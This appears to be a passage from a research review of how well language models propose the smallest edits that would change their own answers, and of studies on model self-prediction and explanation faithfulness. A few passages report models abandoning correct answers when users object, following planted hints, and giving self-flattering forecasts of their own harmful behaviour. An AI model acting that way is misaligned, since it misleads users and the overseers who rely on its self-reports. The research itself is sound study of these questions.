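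| o3 | 100 / 0.16 | 49.6 / 0.02 | 100 / 0.42 | 40.3 / 0.01 | 100 / 0.50 | 31.8 / 0.02 |

### Valid but far too large

With the unconstrained request, the proposals nearly always change the model's answer, but they are much larger than they need to be. o3's proposals change the answer every time on all three tasks, with excess distances of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50. On the income task, 0.16 is equivalent to changing the person's age by 26 years more than necessary. On the heart disease task, 0.50 is equivalent to unnecessarily moving two of the four features across their whole range.

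Exact matches average 2.89%, and almost all of them come from the income task, where the average is 8.5%. On the other two tasks, the average is 0.06%, or about one case in 1,600.

The models tend to repeat the same proposals. When o3 has to turn a cheaper house into one above $1,500,000, it proposes the largest house on the grid (10,000 sq ft, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46% of cases. On the heart disease task, 34% of its proposals are the maximum or minimum point. The income task has no such obvious extreme, since income doesn't simply rise with age. There, Llama 3.3 70B often reaches an income above $50,000 by proposing someone aged 30 to 50 with a bachelor's degree. This may be one reason the overshoot is smaller on that task, though Mayne and colleagues also point out that it has only two features.

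If the model gives the same reply for a house just short of the threshold and for one nowhere near it, the user learns nothing about how the model judged either house. Someone who had never used the model could give that reply, knowing only that bigger houses cost more.

However, this request did not specify a small change, so the models did not violate it. It also listed the permitted values, including the extremes, which may have made the models more likely to choose them.

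### Small but usually invalid

When the models are asked for minimal edits, average validity falls from 97.14% to 36.30% on the income task, from about 96% to 20% on the house task, and from about 98% to 27% on the heart disease task. Most of the proposed edits are too small to cross the decision boundary. Exact matches rise to an average of 14.9%, and the highest rate is 31.5%, for Gemma 2 27B on the income task.

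The few valid proposals are very close to the nearest counterfactual. For o3, the mean excess distance is about 0.02 on income, 0.02 on heart disease and 0.01 on houses, where it is roughly one step of 500 sq ft on the grid.

This apparent precision is weak evidence that the models can identify where their boundaries are. Suppose a rule added 500 sq ft to every cheaper house without consulting any model. That is the smallest possible edit on the grid, so whenever the rule succeeded, its excess distance would be exactly zero. But it would succeed only for houses that were already next to the boundary. Mayne and colleagues explain the models' results in much the same way, saying that very small edits sometimes work because the starting point happened to be close to the boundary.

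A rule that always proposes the largest house would produce the opposite pattern, with near-perfect validity and a large excess distance. Neither pattern requires self-knowledge, but combining high validity with a low excess distance would. The researchers call the pattern a trade-off between validity and minimality, but the task does not require one. For every case, the grid contains a valid counterfactual with an excess distance of zero, and a model that could accurately predict its own decision boundary could propose it.

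On the income task, two models were less likely to find a nearest counterfactual when asked for the smallest edit. DeepSeek-R1 70B found one in 19.7% of cases without being asked and in 4.2% when asked. DeepSeek-R1 32B fell from 6.9% to 3.9%. Without the request, 92.5% of the 70B model's income counterfactuals were valid, with an average excess distance of 0.06. This is one of the better compromises between validity and edit size in the table, although the excess is still equivalent to nearly ten years of age.

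Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results, and no benefit from reasoning at length. With the minimal request, Claude Sonnet 3.7 has the highest validity on income, o3 on houses and DeepSeek-R1 32B on heart disease. DeepSeek-R1 70B, a Llama 70B model with added training in reasoning, has validity 11 points higher than Llama 3.3 70B on houses, 5 points lower on income and about the same on heart disease.

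### Other distances, wordings and temperatures

The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B with three other distance measures to check whether the pattern depends on Gower's distance. The first, proposed by Wachter and colleagues, scales each feature by its median absolute deviation. The second sums squared differences scaled by the standard deviation, and the third compares embeddings of the written descriptions. The researchers divided each excess by the largest distance on the grid to make the results comparable.

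| Distance | Unconstrained: validity / excess | Minimal: validity / excess |
|---|---|---|
| Gower | 100 / 0.139 | 15.2 / 0.031 |
| Median absolute deviation | 100 / 0.140 | 12.7 / 0.017 |
| Squared differences | 100 / 0.103 | 11.9 / 0.0001 |
| Embeddings | 100 / 0.585 | 11.9 / 0.128 |

The pattern is the same with all four measures, though the size of the overshoot varies greatly between them. The paper labels these as results for houses, but the figures for Gower's distance are identical to Llama's figures for income, not houses. The check therefore probably used the income task, where the contrast between the two requests is smaller.

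Next, o3 wrote 20 new wordings of each request, and the researchers tested them all on Llama 3.3 70B with the house task. No wording produced proposals that were both valid and minimal. The new unconstrained requests all kept the lists of permitted values, so this check cannot show whether those lists lead models to choose more extreme values.

Raising the temperature to 1 didn't change the overall pattern, but it did change some individual figures. With the minimal request, Gemma 2 27B's validity on income fell from 50% to 37%. With the unconstrained request, DeepSeek-R1 32B's validity on houses fell from 92% to 78%.

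### Why validity was lower in free text

The near-perfect validity under the unconstrained request seems to conflict with the results from free text. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked the same question about incomes above $50,000 with a very similar prompt, and three of the models they tested are also in the grid study. The table compares validity in per cent.

| Model | Census records | Income grid, unconstrained | Income grid, minimal |
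|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67 | 100 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 34 | 89.0 | 10.5 |

Neither study asked for small changes in the first two columns, but the inputs differ. A census record describes a person's occupation and other circumstances as well as age and education. The valid edits by these three models changed only 9% to 14% of the text on average, so most of the original description remained, and those details could keep the model from changing its answer. The income grid has only two features, so a model that changes both has replaced the person completely. The grid study's prompt also gave the range of each feature, whereas the census prompt gave no ranges.

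On this reading, the census edits fall between the two grid conditions, larger than a minimal edit and smaller than a replacement. Results from two models give this reading some support. When the prompt asked for reasons first and for as few changes as possible, Gemma 2 27B's valid edits to the census records shrank from 14% of the text to 7%, and its validity fell from 100% to 46%. Mistral Small 24B's edits shrank from 5% to 2%, and its validity fell from 53% to 37%. Llama 3.3 70B doesn't fit, because its valid edits grew from 9% to 43% under the same instruction and its validity hardly changed.

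Edit size also varies between tasks in a way that loosely fits a trade-off between validity and small edits. Validity was high for film reviews, and the valid rewrites changed 42% to 80% of the text. Nearly all attempts failed in maths, and the valid edits of most models changed 5% to 7%. But changing a single digit can change the answer to a maths problem, and the reviews were single sentences, so the percentages partly reflect the kind of text.

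The result from Kalyvas and colleagues is harder to reconcile, because they did ask for minimal changes and Qwen 2.5 72B still changed its own answer on 94% of film reviews. This is probably because a small edit to a text can change its meaning a lot. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes one word and moves a review from one end of the scale to the other. A model asked for a minimal edit to a review can therefore keep most of the words and still go far past its decision boundary. On the house grid, by contrast, a small step is always a small change in size or number of rooms.

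### Why a small edit in text may not be minimal

Changing 5% of a review is excessive if changing one word would have been enough, but changing 40% may be minimal if the review is hostile throughout.

In an example that Kalyvas and colleagues print with their prompts, the original review is "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." When asked for minimal changes that would make it positive, the model writes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which takes seven word edits (four replacements and three deletions). When it has to list the responsible words first, it writes that the movie was "engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience", which takes three. Both versions count as positive, so the first was not the smallest edit available. The second may not be the smallest either, because nobody tested whether the review would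 still count as positive with "predictable" put back.

Restoring the original words one at a time or in groups, and keeping only the necessary changes, would shorten many edits but would not guarantee the shortest one. *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (2022) defines a counterfactual as minimal if no smaller part of its edits would have changed the model's output, and as optimal if no other counterfactual is closer to the original input. A minimal counterfactual need not be optimal.

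In the house example, suppose that adding one bathroom and one floor together would change the model's answer, but adding either alone would not. Neither change could then be undone without restoring the original answer, yet the edit has a distance of 0.167, compared with 0.039 for the 4,500 sq ft house. Mayne and colleagues use "minimal" in the stricter sense of having the smallest possible distance.

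External editing tools, like models that explain themselves, face some tension between keeping edits small and making them succeed. *CREST* (2023) describes an earlier tool, MiCE, which uses a binary search to look for strictly minimal edits, a process that takes a lot of computation. *CREST* also reports that optimising directly for closeness can make counterfactuals less valid and less fluent.

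### How far the result reaches

Mayne and colleagues argue that models that fail with two to four features will probably struggle with more, because the nearest counterfactual becomes harder to find. That is reasonable for tabular data but doesn't carry over directly to text, where a model can use common knowledge about which words are positive or negative.

The grids also contain strange cases, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate or a 500 sq ft house with five bedrooms and four bathrooms. Each counts as much as an ordinary case in the averages. When the nearest counterfactual is one of these, a model that proposes a more believable person or house is scored as overshooting, even though a user might prefer its answer. This can't explain why o3 tends to choose the largest house on the grid, but it may inflate some of the smaller excess distances on the income task.

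All three tasks have only two possible answers. With more, a proposed edit could change the model's answer without producing the target answer, which would probably lower validity further.

Excess distance also ignores invalid proposals, as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge. Most proposals are invalid with the minimal request, and the averages do not distinguish a proposal one step short of the boundary from one far from it. A model that usually missed by one step would have very low validity, even though it could locate its own decision boundary fairly accurately. On the income task, their plots show that o3 places more of its proposals close to the boundary than Llama 3.3 70B does, though many of them are still invalid.

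Studies of newer models have measured other things. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as the same camera. They asked each model to change the records so that its decision would reverse, and scored validity but not the distance to the nearest reversal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest validity, and all three models did much worse on artificial records with over 100 attributes each.

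Teofili and colleagues also compared the edits a model proposed for the same pair under three prompt styles, and the edits often differed. Different edits can't all be the nearest counterfactual unless they are tied, so some were probably larger than necessary.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which has the same lead author as the grid study, covers 18 models and uses income and heart disease tasks much like those above. The researchers chose the altered cases themselves from real data, with at most two features changed. Other models made 11% to 37% fewer errors in predicting a model's answers to those cases when they were given its explanation.

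## Why models misjudge where their own answers change

According to Mayne and colleagues, a model must meet three conditions to propose the smallest edit that changes its answer. Its decision boundary must stay in roughly the same place, it must be able to tell which of two edits is smaller, and it must accurately predict how it would answer the edited input. They tested each condition separately to find out why the models so rarely found the nearest counterfactual on the grids of people, houses and patients.

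### Whether the boundary moves

A language model may change its answer when someone rewords the question. If rewording moved the whole decision boundary, the nearest counterfactual would have no fixed location. Mayne and colleagues tested this by having o3 write 50 versions of the income question and giving them all to Llama 3.3 70B, at a temperature of 1 instead of 0. The answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary.

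Of the edits that had originally failed, 91.4% also failed under all 50 versions. Llama 3.3 70B had about 1,630 failed edits on this task, so only about 140 would have worked under at least one of the new wordings. This suggests that most of the failed edits did not stop just short of the boundary. If they had, many would have landed in the band where answers vary, and at least one of the 50 versions would probably have made them valid. The check covers only one model and the task with two features, so a moving boundary could still explain more of the failures in other models or tasks.

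### Whether models can compare distances

In the second test, each model saw a house and four randomly chosen alternatives, and had to pick the closest one by Gower's distance. Random guessing would be right in 25% of the 1,000 rounds. The table compares the results with how often the same models found a nearest counterfactual when asked for a minimal edit. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Closest house picked | Nearest counterfactual, income | Nearest counterfactual, houses | Nearest counterfactual, heart disease |
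|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 58.1 | 31.5 | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70.7 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.9 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.3 | 31.1 | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 98.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 99.8 | 4.2 | 13.2 | 17.3 |
| o3 | 100 | 26.2 | 23.9 | 17.5 |

The three models that reason at length almost never picked the wrong house, while the other four were wrong in more than a quarter of the rounds. Mayne and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning from the main task, and the model calculated Gower's distance correctly in every case they reviewed.

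They conclude that trouble with distances may hold back the weaker models but can't explain why the strongest ones fail. Skill with distances does seem to help somewhat. On the two tasks with four features, the three reasoning models found a nearest counterfactual more often than any other model, though each did so less than a quarter of the time. On the income task, the two DeepSeek models came last.

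### Whether models try to predict themselves

Mayne and colleagues examined 30 randomly selected reasoning traces in which DeepSeek-R1 70B looked for a minimal edit to a house. The model typically listed several candidate houses, calculated how far each was from the original, and chose one. It did not explicitly consider in any of the 30 traces whether it would itself value the candidate above or below $1,500,000. It often wrote about the decision boundary as if the boundary belonged to another model that it could not examine.

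This is odd because the model could have answered the original question for each candidate. Written reasoning doesn't necessarily include everything that influences a model's answer, so the model may have done some forecasting that doesn't appear in the text.

The researchers then told DeepSeek-R1 70B to make such forecasts, using a plan with six steps:

1. Propose a candidate edit.
2. Imagine receiving the edited house in a new conversation, and predict the answer.
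3. Use the prediction to judge whether the edit would work and whether it is small enough.
4. Revise the candidate accordingly.
5. Repeat this for at least five different candidates.
6. Choose the smallest edit that should work.

The prompt also explained that a separate instance of the model would evaluate the result. The model followed the plan and wrote out its predictions, but validity on the house task rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, or about 30 more houses out of 1,600. Mean excess distance also rose, from 0.025 to 0.033. Mayne and colleagues noticed that the predictions were often wrong, although they did not measure how often. A failure to try therefore explains at most part of the problem.

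### The argument from training

Mayne and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in how companies train language models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model can reliably propose edits that are both valid and minimal only if it can predict its own answers to other inputs.
2. Ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers.
3. Models are therefore bad at it, and so they are bad at minimal edits.

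On the grids, the model replies once and cannot test its edit, so it has to predict its answer to the edited version. This prediction need not rely on special knowledge of itself. If all language models put the boundary between cheaper and more expensive houses in about the same place, knowing how such models generally judge houses would be enough. Some tasks also have correct answers that don't depend on any model. To edit a maths problem so that its answer becomes 25, a model can write a problem whose correct answer is 25 and rely on solving it correctly.

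The claim about rewards is plausible for the standard training methods. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting existing text, most of which is about the outside world. Later stages reward answers that people prefer or that an automatic check confirms. None of these stages rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) make the same point about pretraining and training on human preferences in *Strangers to Themselves*. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* offers a small piece of evidence that ordinary training may still have some effect. In its analysis of successive versions of the Olmo 3 model, explanations seemed to become more faithful during the later stages of training.

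The weakest step in the argument is the inference that models lack this ability because they were not rewarded for it. Language models pick up many skills that nobody rewarded directly, and a model already has everything it needs to produce its own answers. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes a way a model could use this, called self-simulation, in which it internally computes the answer it would give to an imagined question and then reports something about that answer.

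Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They argue that a model produces its explanations by the same process as its predictions and has no access to information about how that process went. This is a serious objection to trusting a model's account of why it rated a patient as high-risk, but a weaker one to trusting its counterfactuals. A model can propose a blood pressure that would change the rating by predicting its next answer, without a record of how it reached the last one.

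Only experiments can settle whether models are bad at predicting their own answers. Binder and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to imagine receiving a prompt and to report one property of the answer they would give, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. The models could not write out the answer first. Without training for the task, they did about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common property. After GPT-4o was trained on examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

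In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked a question much closer to the one behind an SCE. They gave models prompts with a planted hint. In some prompts, a user asked whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly and added their own opinion. In others, an exam question came with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. In every test case, the model had given the answer that the hint favoured, and the researchers asked it whether its answer would change without the hint. The correct reply was yes in half of the cases.

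Qwen3-8B replied yes almost every time. Qwen3.5-397B replied no every time for the online posts and about nine times in ten for the exam questions. Karvonen and colleagues asked an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, the same question about the same transcripts. The table shows the resulting accuracy in per cent, calculated from their published error rates.

| Case | The model about itself | Claude Opus 4.8 about that model |
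|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, online posts | 50 | 78 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 50 | 83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, online posts | 50 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 59 | 80 |

A model that always gives the same reply may still have some relevant information that its one-word answer doesn't show. Even so, an outside reader of the transcript judged where these models' answers change much more accurately than the models did.

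These results support the conclusion that untrained models predict their own answers poorly. They also partly support the argument from training, since both groups found that models improve when trained on the task. But the missing reward may not be the only obstacle, since GPT-4o still got about half of its predictions wrong after training.

### Self-knowledge and general knowledge

A counterfactual that changes a model's answer does not prove that the model knows how it decides. If the model has classified a glowing film review as positive, it can change its answer by writing a hostile review that any competent classifier would label negative.

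Suppose that for a certain kind of house, model A switches to "above $1,500,000" at 4,500 sq ft and model B switches at 6,000. Each is asked to edit a 3,000 sq ft house so that its own answer becomes "above $1,500,000". If both propose 10,000 sq ft, both edits are valid but reveal nothing about either model. If both propose 5,000, A passes and B fails, but only because the same guess happens to be above A's switching point and below B's. The edits would reflect something about each model only if, across many such houses, A tended to propose about 4,500 and B about 6,000.

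A good control would therefore test each model's edits on every other model, and have other models write edits for the one under study using the same information. If models have special information about themselves, each model's edits should work best on that model. Inputs that the models classify differently would provide the clearest test. Mayne and colleagues' maps contain seven models' answers for every case on the grids, so anyone with the data could check whether o3's edits also change GPT-4.1's answers, but their paper doesn't report this comparison.

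Other researchers have used controls of this kind to study self-prediction. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets the standard that a model should beat any other model with the same external information. In one experiment, models judged whether a sentence was generated at a low or a high temperature. Some judged their own sentences, while others saw only the prompt and a sentence by another model.

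Binder and colleagues made the comparison stricter by training Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour and GPT-4o to predict Llama's, using the same number and mix of examples for each. On new datasets, Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions followed the new behaviour, which suggests that it had not simply memorised facts about its earlier behaviour. The advantage was limited to simple tasks, and models still struggled to predict features of long outputs such as stories.

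An advantage like this may arise simply because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models trained on different data differ in many ways, which alone could make one of them better at predicting itself than at predicting the other. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, with no extra advantage when the other model was an exact match. In that paper's view, models do predict themselves better, because the predictor and the model being predicted have the same learned concepts, but this does not demonstrate awareness of their own processing.

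For someone who wants a usable counterfactual, this dispute about mechanisms matters less than whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 examples of how edits to a prompt changed Qwen's behaviour, then did the same with Llama as the subject. In both cases, the other model predicted the subject's behaviour as well as the subject did.

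The evidence on trained models is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues cite another group that did find an advantage with the same two models on a narrower task with planted hints, but Binder and colleagues had found none on that kind of task. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it may require more training data to appear on a more varied task.

Blandfort and Pawar ran the broadest comparison, mostly without special training. They tested 12 model configurations: six small and medium models, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. In nine sets of tests, they measured how often each configuration showed behaviors such as abandoning a correct exam answer when a user objected. They then checked how well different forecasts matched the way these rates varied across situations. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and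 0 means no match.

| Basis for the prediction | Mean correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its forecast about itself, with a record of its behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| Its forecast about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its forecast about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
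| The average of other models' forecasts about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Models forecast better when they saw the exact questions, but not when they were asked about themselves. Each model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Asking a model about itself mainly made its forecasts more flattering. When the behaviour was harmful, models working from a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

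The three newer models did not forecast detectably better than the smaller ones. On the four sets of tests that allowed a fair comparison, the newer models' correlation was 0.36 with the exact questions, against 0.32 for the smaller models. The uncertainty is too large to rule out a small improvement.

This result does not carry over directly to decision boundaries, because Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates over many prompts, whereas an SCE depends on the answer to one edited input. They suggest that this difference matters, since a model computes its answer to a single prompt in one pass, but no single pass contains its overall rate of giving in to users. Predicting the answer for one edited house is closer to the task Binder and colleagues set, on which training did help.

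### Explanations that help an observer predict

Other studies have tested whether reading a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs, as an informative explanation should. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. The idea is older, but Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply it to free-form explanations by language models.

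In one example, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, and explains that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answers that pork belly is not.

For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions. People judged what answer the explanation implied for each question, and the researchers compared these judgements with the actual answers of the model that gave the explanation. Precision is the share that match, excluding questions whose answer people could not infer from the explanation. Explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on tasks with two possible answers. Explanations that people found more convincing were not more precise.

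To check the method, the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect a bad explanation. But they did not test how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, so the 80% figure does not show that the explanations helped.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added a comparison between predictions made with and without the model's explanation. It used yes-or-no questions on general knowledge and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. An observer saw the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, predicted the model's new answer, and then predicted it again with the explanation. The researchers created the changed questions in seven ways, from replacing a key word to adding background facts.

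When the observers were language models, the explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker observer and 15 for a stronger one. Some of the gain may have come from a greater willingness to guess, since the observers first had to decide whether they could infer an answer at all. On the questions with added facts, the weaker observer started at 40.5% accuracy, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

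People gained much less, with accuracy rising only from 61.4% to 63.4% across 28 participants and 700 questions about GPT-4. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Explanations helped most when they included a criterion that also applied to the changed question, and helped little when the new question altered a condition they had not covered. Sometimes participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

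*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured the benefit for language models as observers on a much larger scale, with 7,000 pairs of original and altered cases from seven datasets. Five models acted as observers and predicted the answers of the 18 models under study, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some models served in both roles. The paper's measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the observers' errors that the explanations remove:

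gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If observers are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with one, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The models' gains of 11% to 37% amount to between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Gains ranged from 6.0% on a dataset of moral dilemmas about car accidents to 42.8% on one about diagnosing diabetes. Random variation in the models' answers limits how large the gain can be. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect observer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, compared with the actual 35.6%.

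For the three best models in each of five families, the researchers also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same original answer.

| Family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

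A model's own explanation was consistently more useful to observers than one from a model in another family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the advantage may come from access to their own written reasoning, though it also appears for the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason at length before answering. The comparison did not include models from the same family, so an explanation from a very similar model might have been just as useful. Between 88% and 95% of the gain remained when the explanation came from another model, so most of what the observers learned was apparently common to any model that would give the same answer.

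Karvonen and colleagues got a less favourable result on ordinary conversations. Their system, CHIVE, uses an AI investigator to find unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real user prompts. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short piece of code with a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range of possible values in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

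The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by at most 15. Five models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the claims with and without the original model's explanation of its behaviour. Without special training, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B gave explanations that did not help the five models judge the claims.

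Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because their tasks differ. A table of patient data has few features, so an explanation that mentions the right one will often be useful, but there are many possible causes in a long conversation, and an explanation may never mention the one that the edit changes. CHIVE also selects for odd behaviour, often mistakes, which is probably where a model's explanation of itself is least reliable. The choice of models is a less likely reason, since both studies tested Qwen 3 models and the study of tabular data found a benefit with them.

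### How a misplaced boundary can still give good predictions

The favourable results don't contradict the failures on the grids, because predicting most cases is much easier than finding the exact point where the answer changes. For the 60-year-old patient, the model's answer changes between a systolic blood pressure of 128 and 129. If the model's explanation led an observer to believe that it changes between 134 and 135, the observer would mispredict only the whole-number readings from 129 to 134.

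If the observer predicts the model's answer for every reading from 90 to 180, the predictions will be wrong only for the six readings from 129 to 134, and right in 85 of 91 cases, or 93%. Now suppose the model makes the same six errors when predicting its own answers, and has to propose the smallest change that would lower the patient's risk from "high" to "low". It will propose 134 for the patient's reading of 135 and for any higher reading, and the edit will fail every time.

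An explanation can thus be useful if it identifies which features matter and which way they push the answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the observers also knew the model's answer to the original case, and the altered cases came from real data rather than points close to the decision boundary. A minimal edit has to locate that boundary accurately, because a small error there changes the outcome.

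Even an explanation that gives a clear rule may be wrong in close cases. Between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it does not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

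None of the four studies sorted its altered inputs by distance from the model's decision boundary. It is therefore unclear whether explanations help observers with the close cases that a minimal counterfactual depends on, or only with the easier ones farther away.

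## Testing candidate edits and training models on their own behaviour

A model that predicts its own answers poorly can still help explain them if someone checks the edits it proposes. In the heart disease example, the clinician could enter a blood pressure of 110 in a new session, see whether the model answers "low risk", and ask for another edit if it doesn't. Some researchers have automated such checks. Others train models on how their own answers change when the input changes, hoping to make the models' explanations more accurate.

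### Sampling several edits and keeping those that work

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) had three small models sort 200 food recall notices into six kinds of hazard, such as biological, chemical or allergens. They asked each model to edit the notice so that its decision would change, changing as few words as possible. The edits were valid 11% of the time for Gemma 1.1 2B, 29% for Llama 3 8B and 41% for Gemma 1.1 7B. On film reviews, which had just two labels, the figures were 39%, 94% and 95%.

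The models could usually find the important word in a recall notice but often didn't replace it with anything useful. Llama changed "salmonella" to "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard, and the Gemma models only put "salmonella" in bold type. The prompt didn't name a target label, and the researchers suggest that naming one would help.

In *Mind the Gap*, a follow-up covering three tasks and models from 1B to 70B parameters, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) solved the validity problem by sampling. They generated several candidate edits, submitted them to the model, and kept those that changed its prediction. They used a high temperature because at a temperature of 0 the model would produce much the same edit every time.

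Randl and colleagues also introduce a formula for estimating how many tries the method needs. The simplest estimate of this kind comes from elementary probability. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For that chance to reach c, the number of tries must satisfy

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

At Llama 3 8B's success rate of 29% on the recall notices, it takes nine tries to have at least a 95% chance of a valid edit. It takes 26 tries at Gemma 2B's rate of 11%, and two at Llama's rate of 94% on film reviews.

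This calculation assumes that an average over many texts applies to each one. If Llama's edits succeeded 58% of the time on half of the notices and never on the other half, the average would still be 29%, but no number of tries would produce valid edits for more than half of the notices. A model that always replaces one bacterium with another would have this problem.

Testing several candidates can also let some pass by chance. If the model samples its label at random, an edited text near the decision boundary might receive the target label in one run out of ten. With nine such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. Testing at a temperature of 0, or labelling each successful candidate several more times, would remove most of the candidates that passed by chance.

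On average, the sampling method was 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard technique that removes many different combinations of words and uses the resulting outputs to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. However, SHAP scores every word, while a counterfactual shows one specific change that leads to another label.

### Revising an edit that failed

Independent sampling makes no use of what went wrong in earlier attempts. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, present a system called iFlip that gives a failed edit back to the model that wrote it. It works as follows:

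1. A classifier labels the original text, and the system sets a different label as the target.
2. A language model edits the text to get the target label.
3. The classifier labels the edited text. If it gives the target label, the system stops and returns the edit.
4. Otherwise, the language model receives the original text, the failed edit, both labels and some feedback, and writes a new edit.
5. The system repeats steps 3 and 4 until an edit succeeds or it reaches a limit, which was five revisions in the main experiments.

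The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its current label, a list of the words that most influenced the classifier, or the language model's written critique of its own edit.

In these experiments, OLMo 2 7B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the edits, and the classifier was BERT, a much smaller and older language model trained separately for each task. The results are therefore about textual counterfactuals written by a separate model, not SCEs, although the same loop could use one model in both roles.

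On average, iFlip's flip rate, the share of its edits that changed BERT's label, was 78.8% higher in relative terms than that of three earlier methods. The embedding similarity between the original and edited texts was 4.95% lower. Similarity fell further on news articles, which BERT sorted into four topics. For Qwen3 32B, switching from a single plain request to iFlip with written critiques raised the flip rate from 16% to 73% but lowered the similarity from 0.86 to 0.54.

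Wang and colleagues also tested how much the feedback matters by removing it or replacing it with useless hints. The table gives the flip rates, in per cent, for OLMo 2 7B's edits, as judged by BERT. In the last two columns, BERT classified how a second sentence relates to a first, and OLMo could edit only one of them.

| Method | Film reviews | News | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
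| One plain request | 58.5 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 40.4 |
| Revisions without feedback | 96.4 | 74.2 | 50.8 | 77.8 |
| Revisions with randomly chosen words | 97.0 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 76.4 |
| Revisions with important words, by SHAP | 96.8 | 80.2 | 58.7 | 76.0 |
| Revisions with BERT's confidence | 96.4 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 82.6 |
| Revisions with written critiques | 98.4 | 73.5 | 63.8 | 77.0 |

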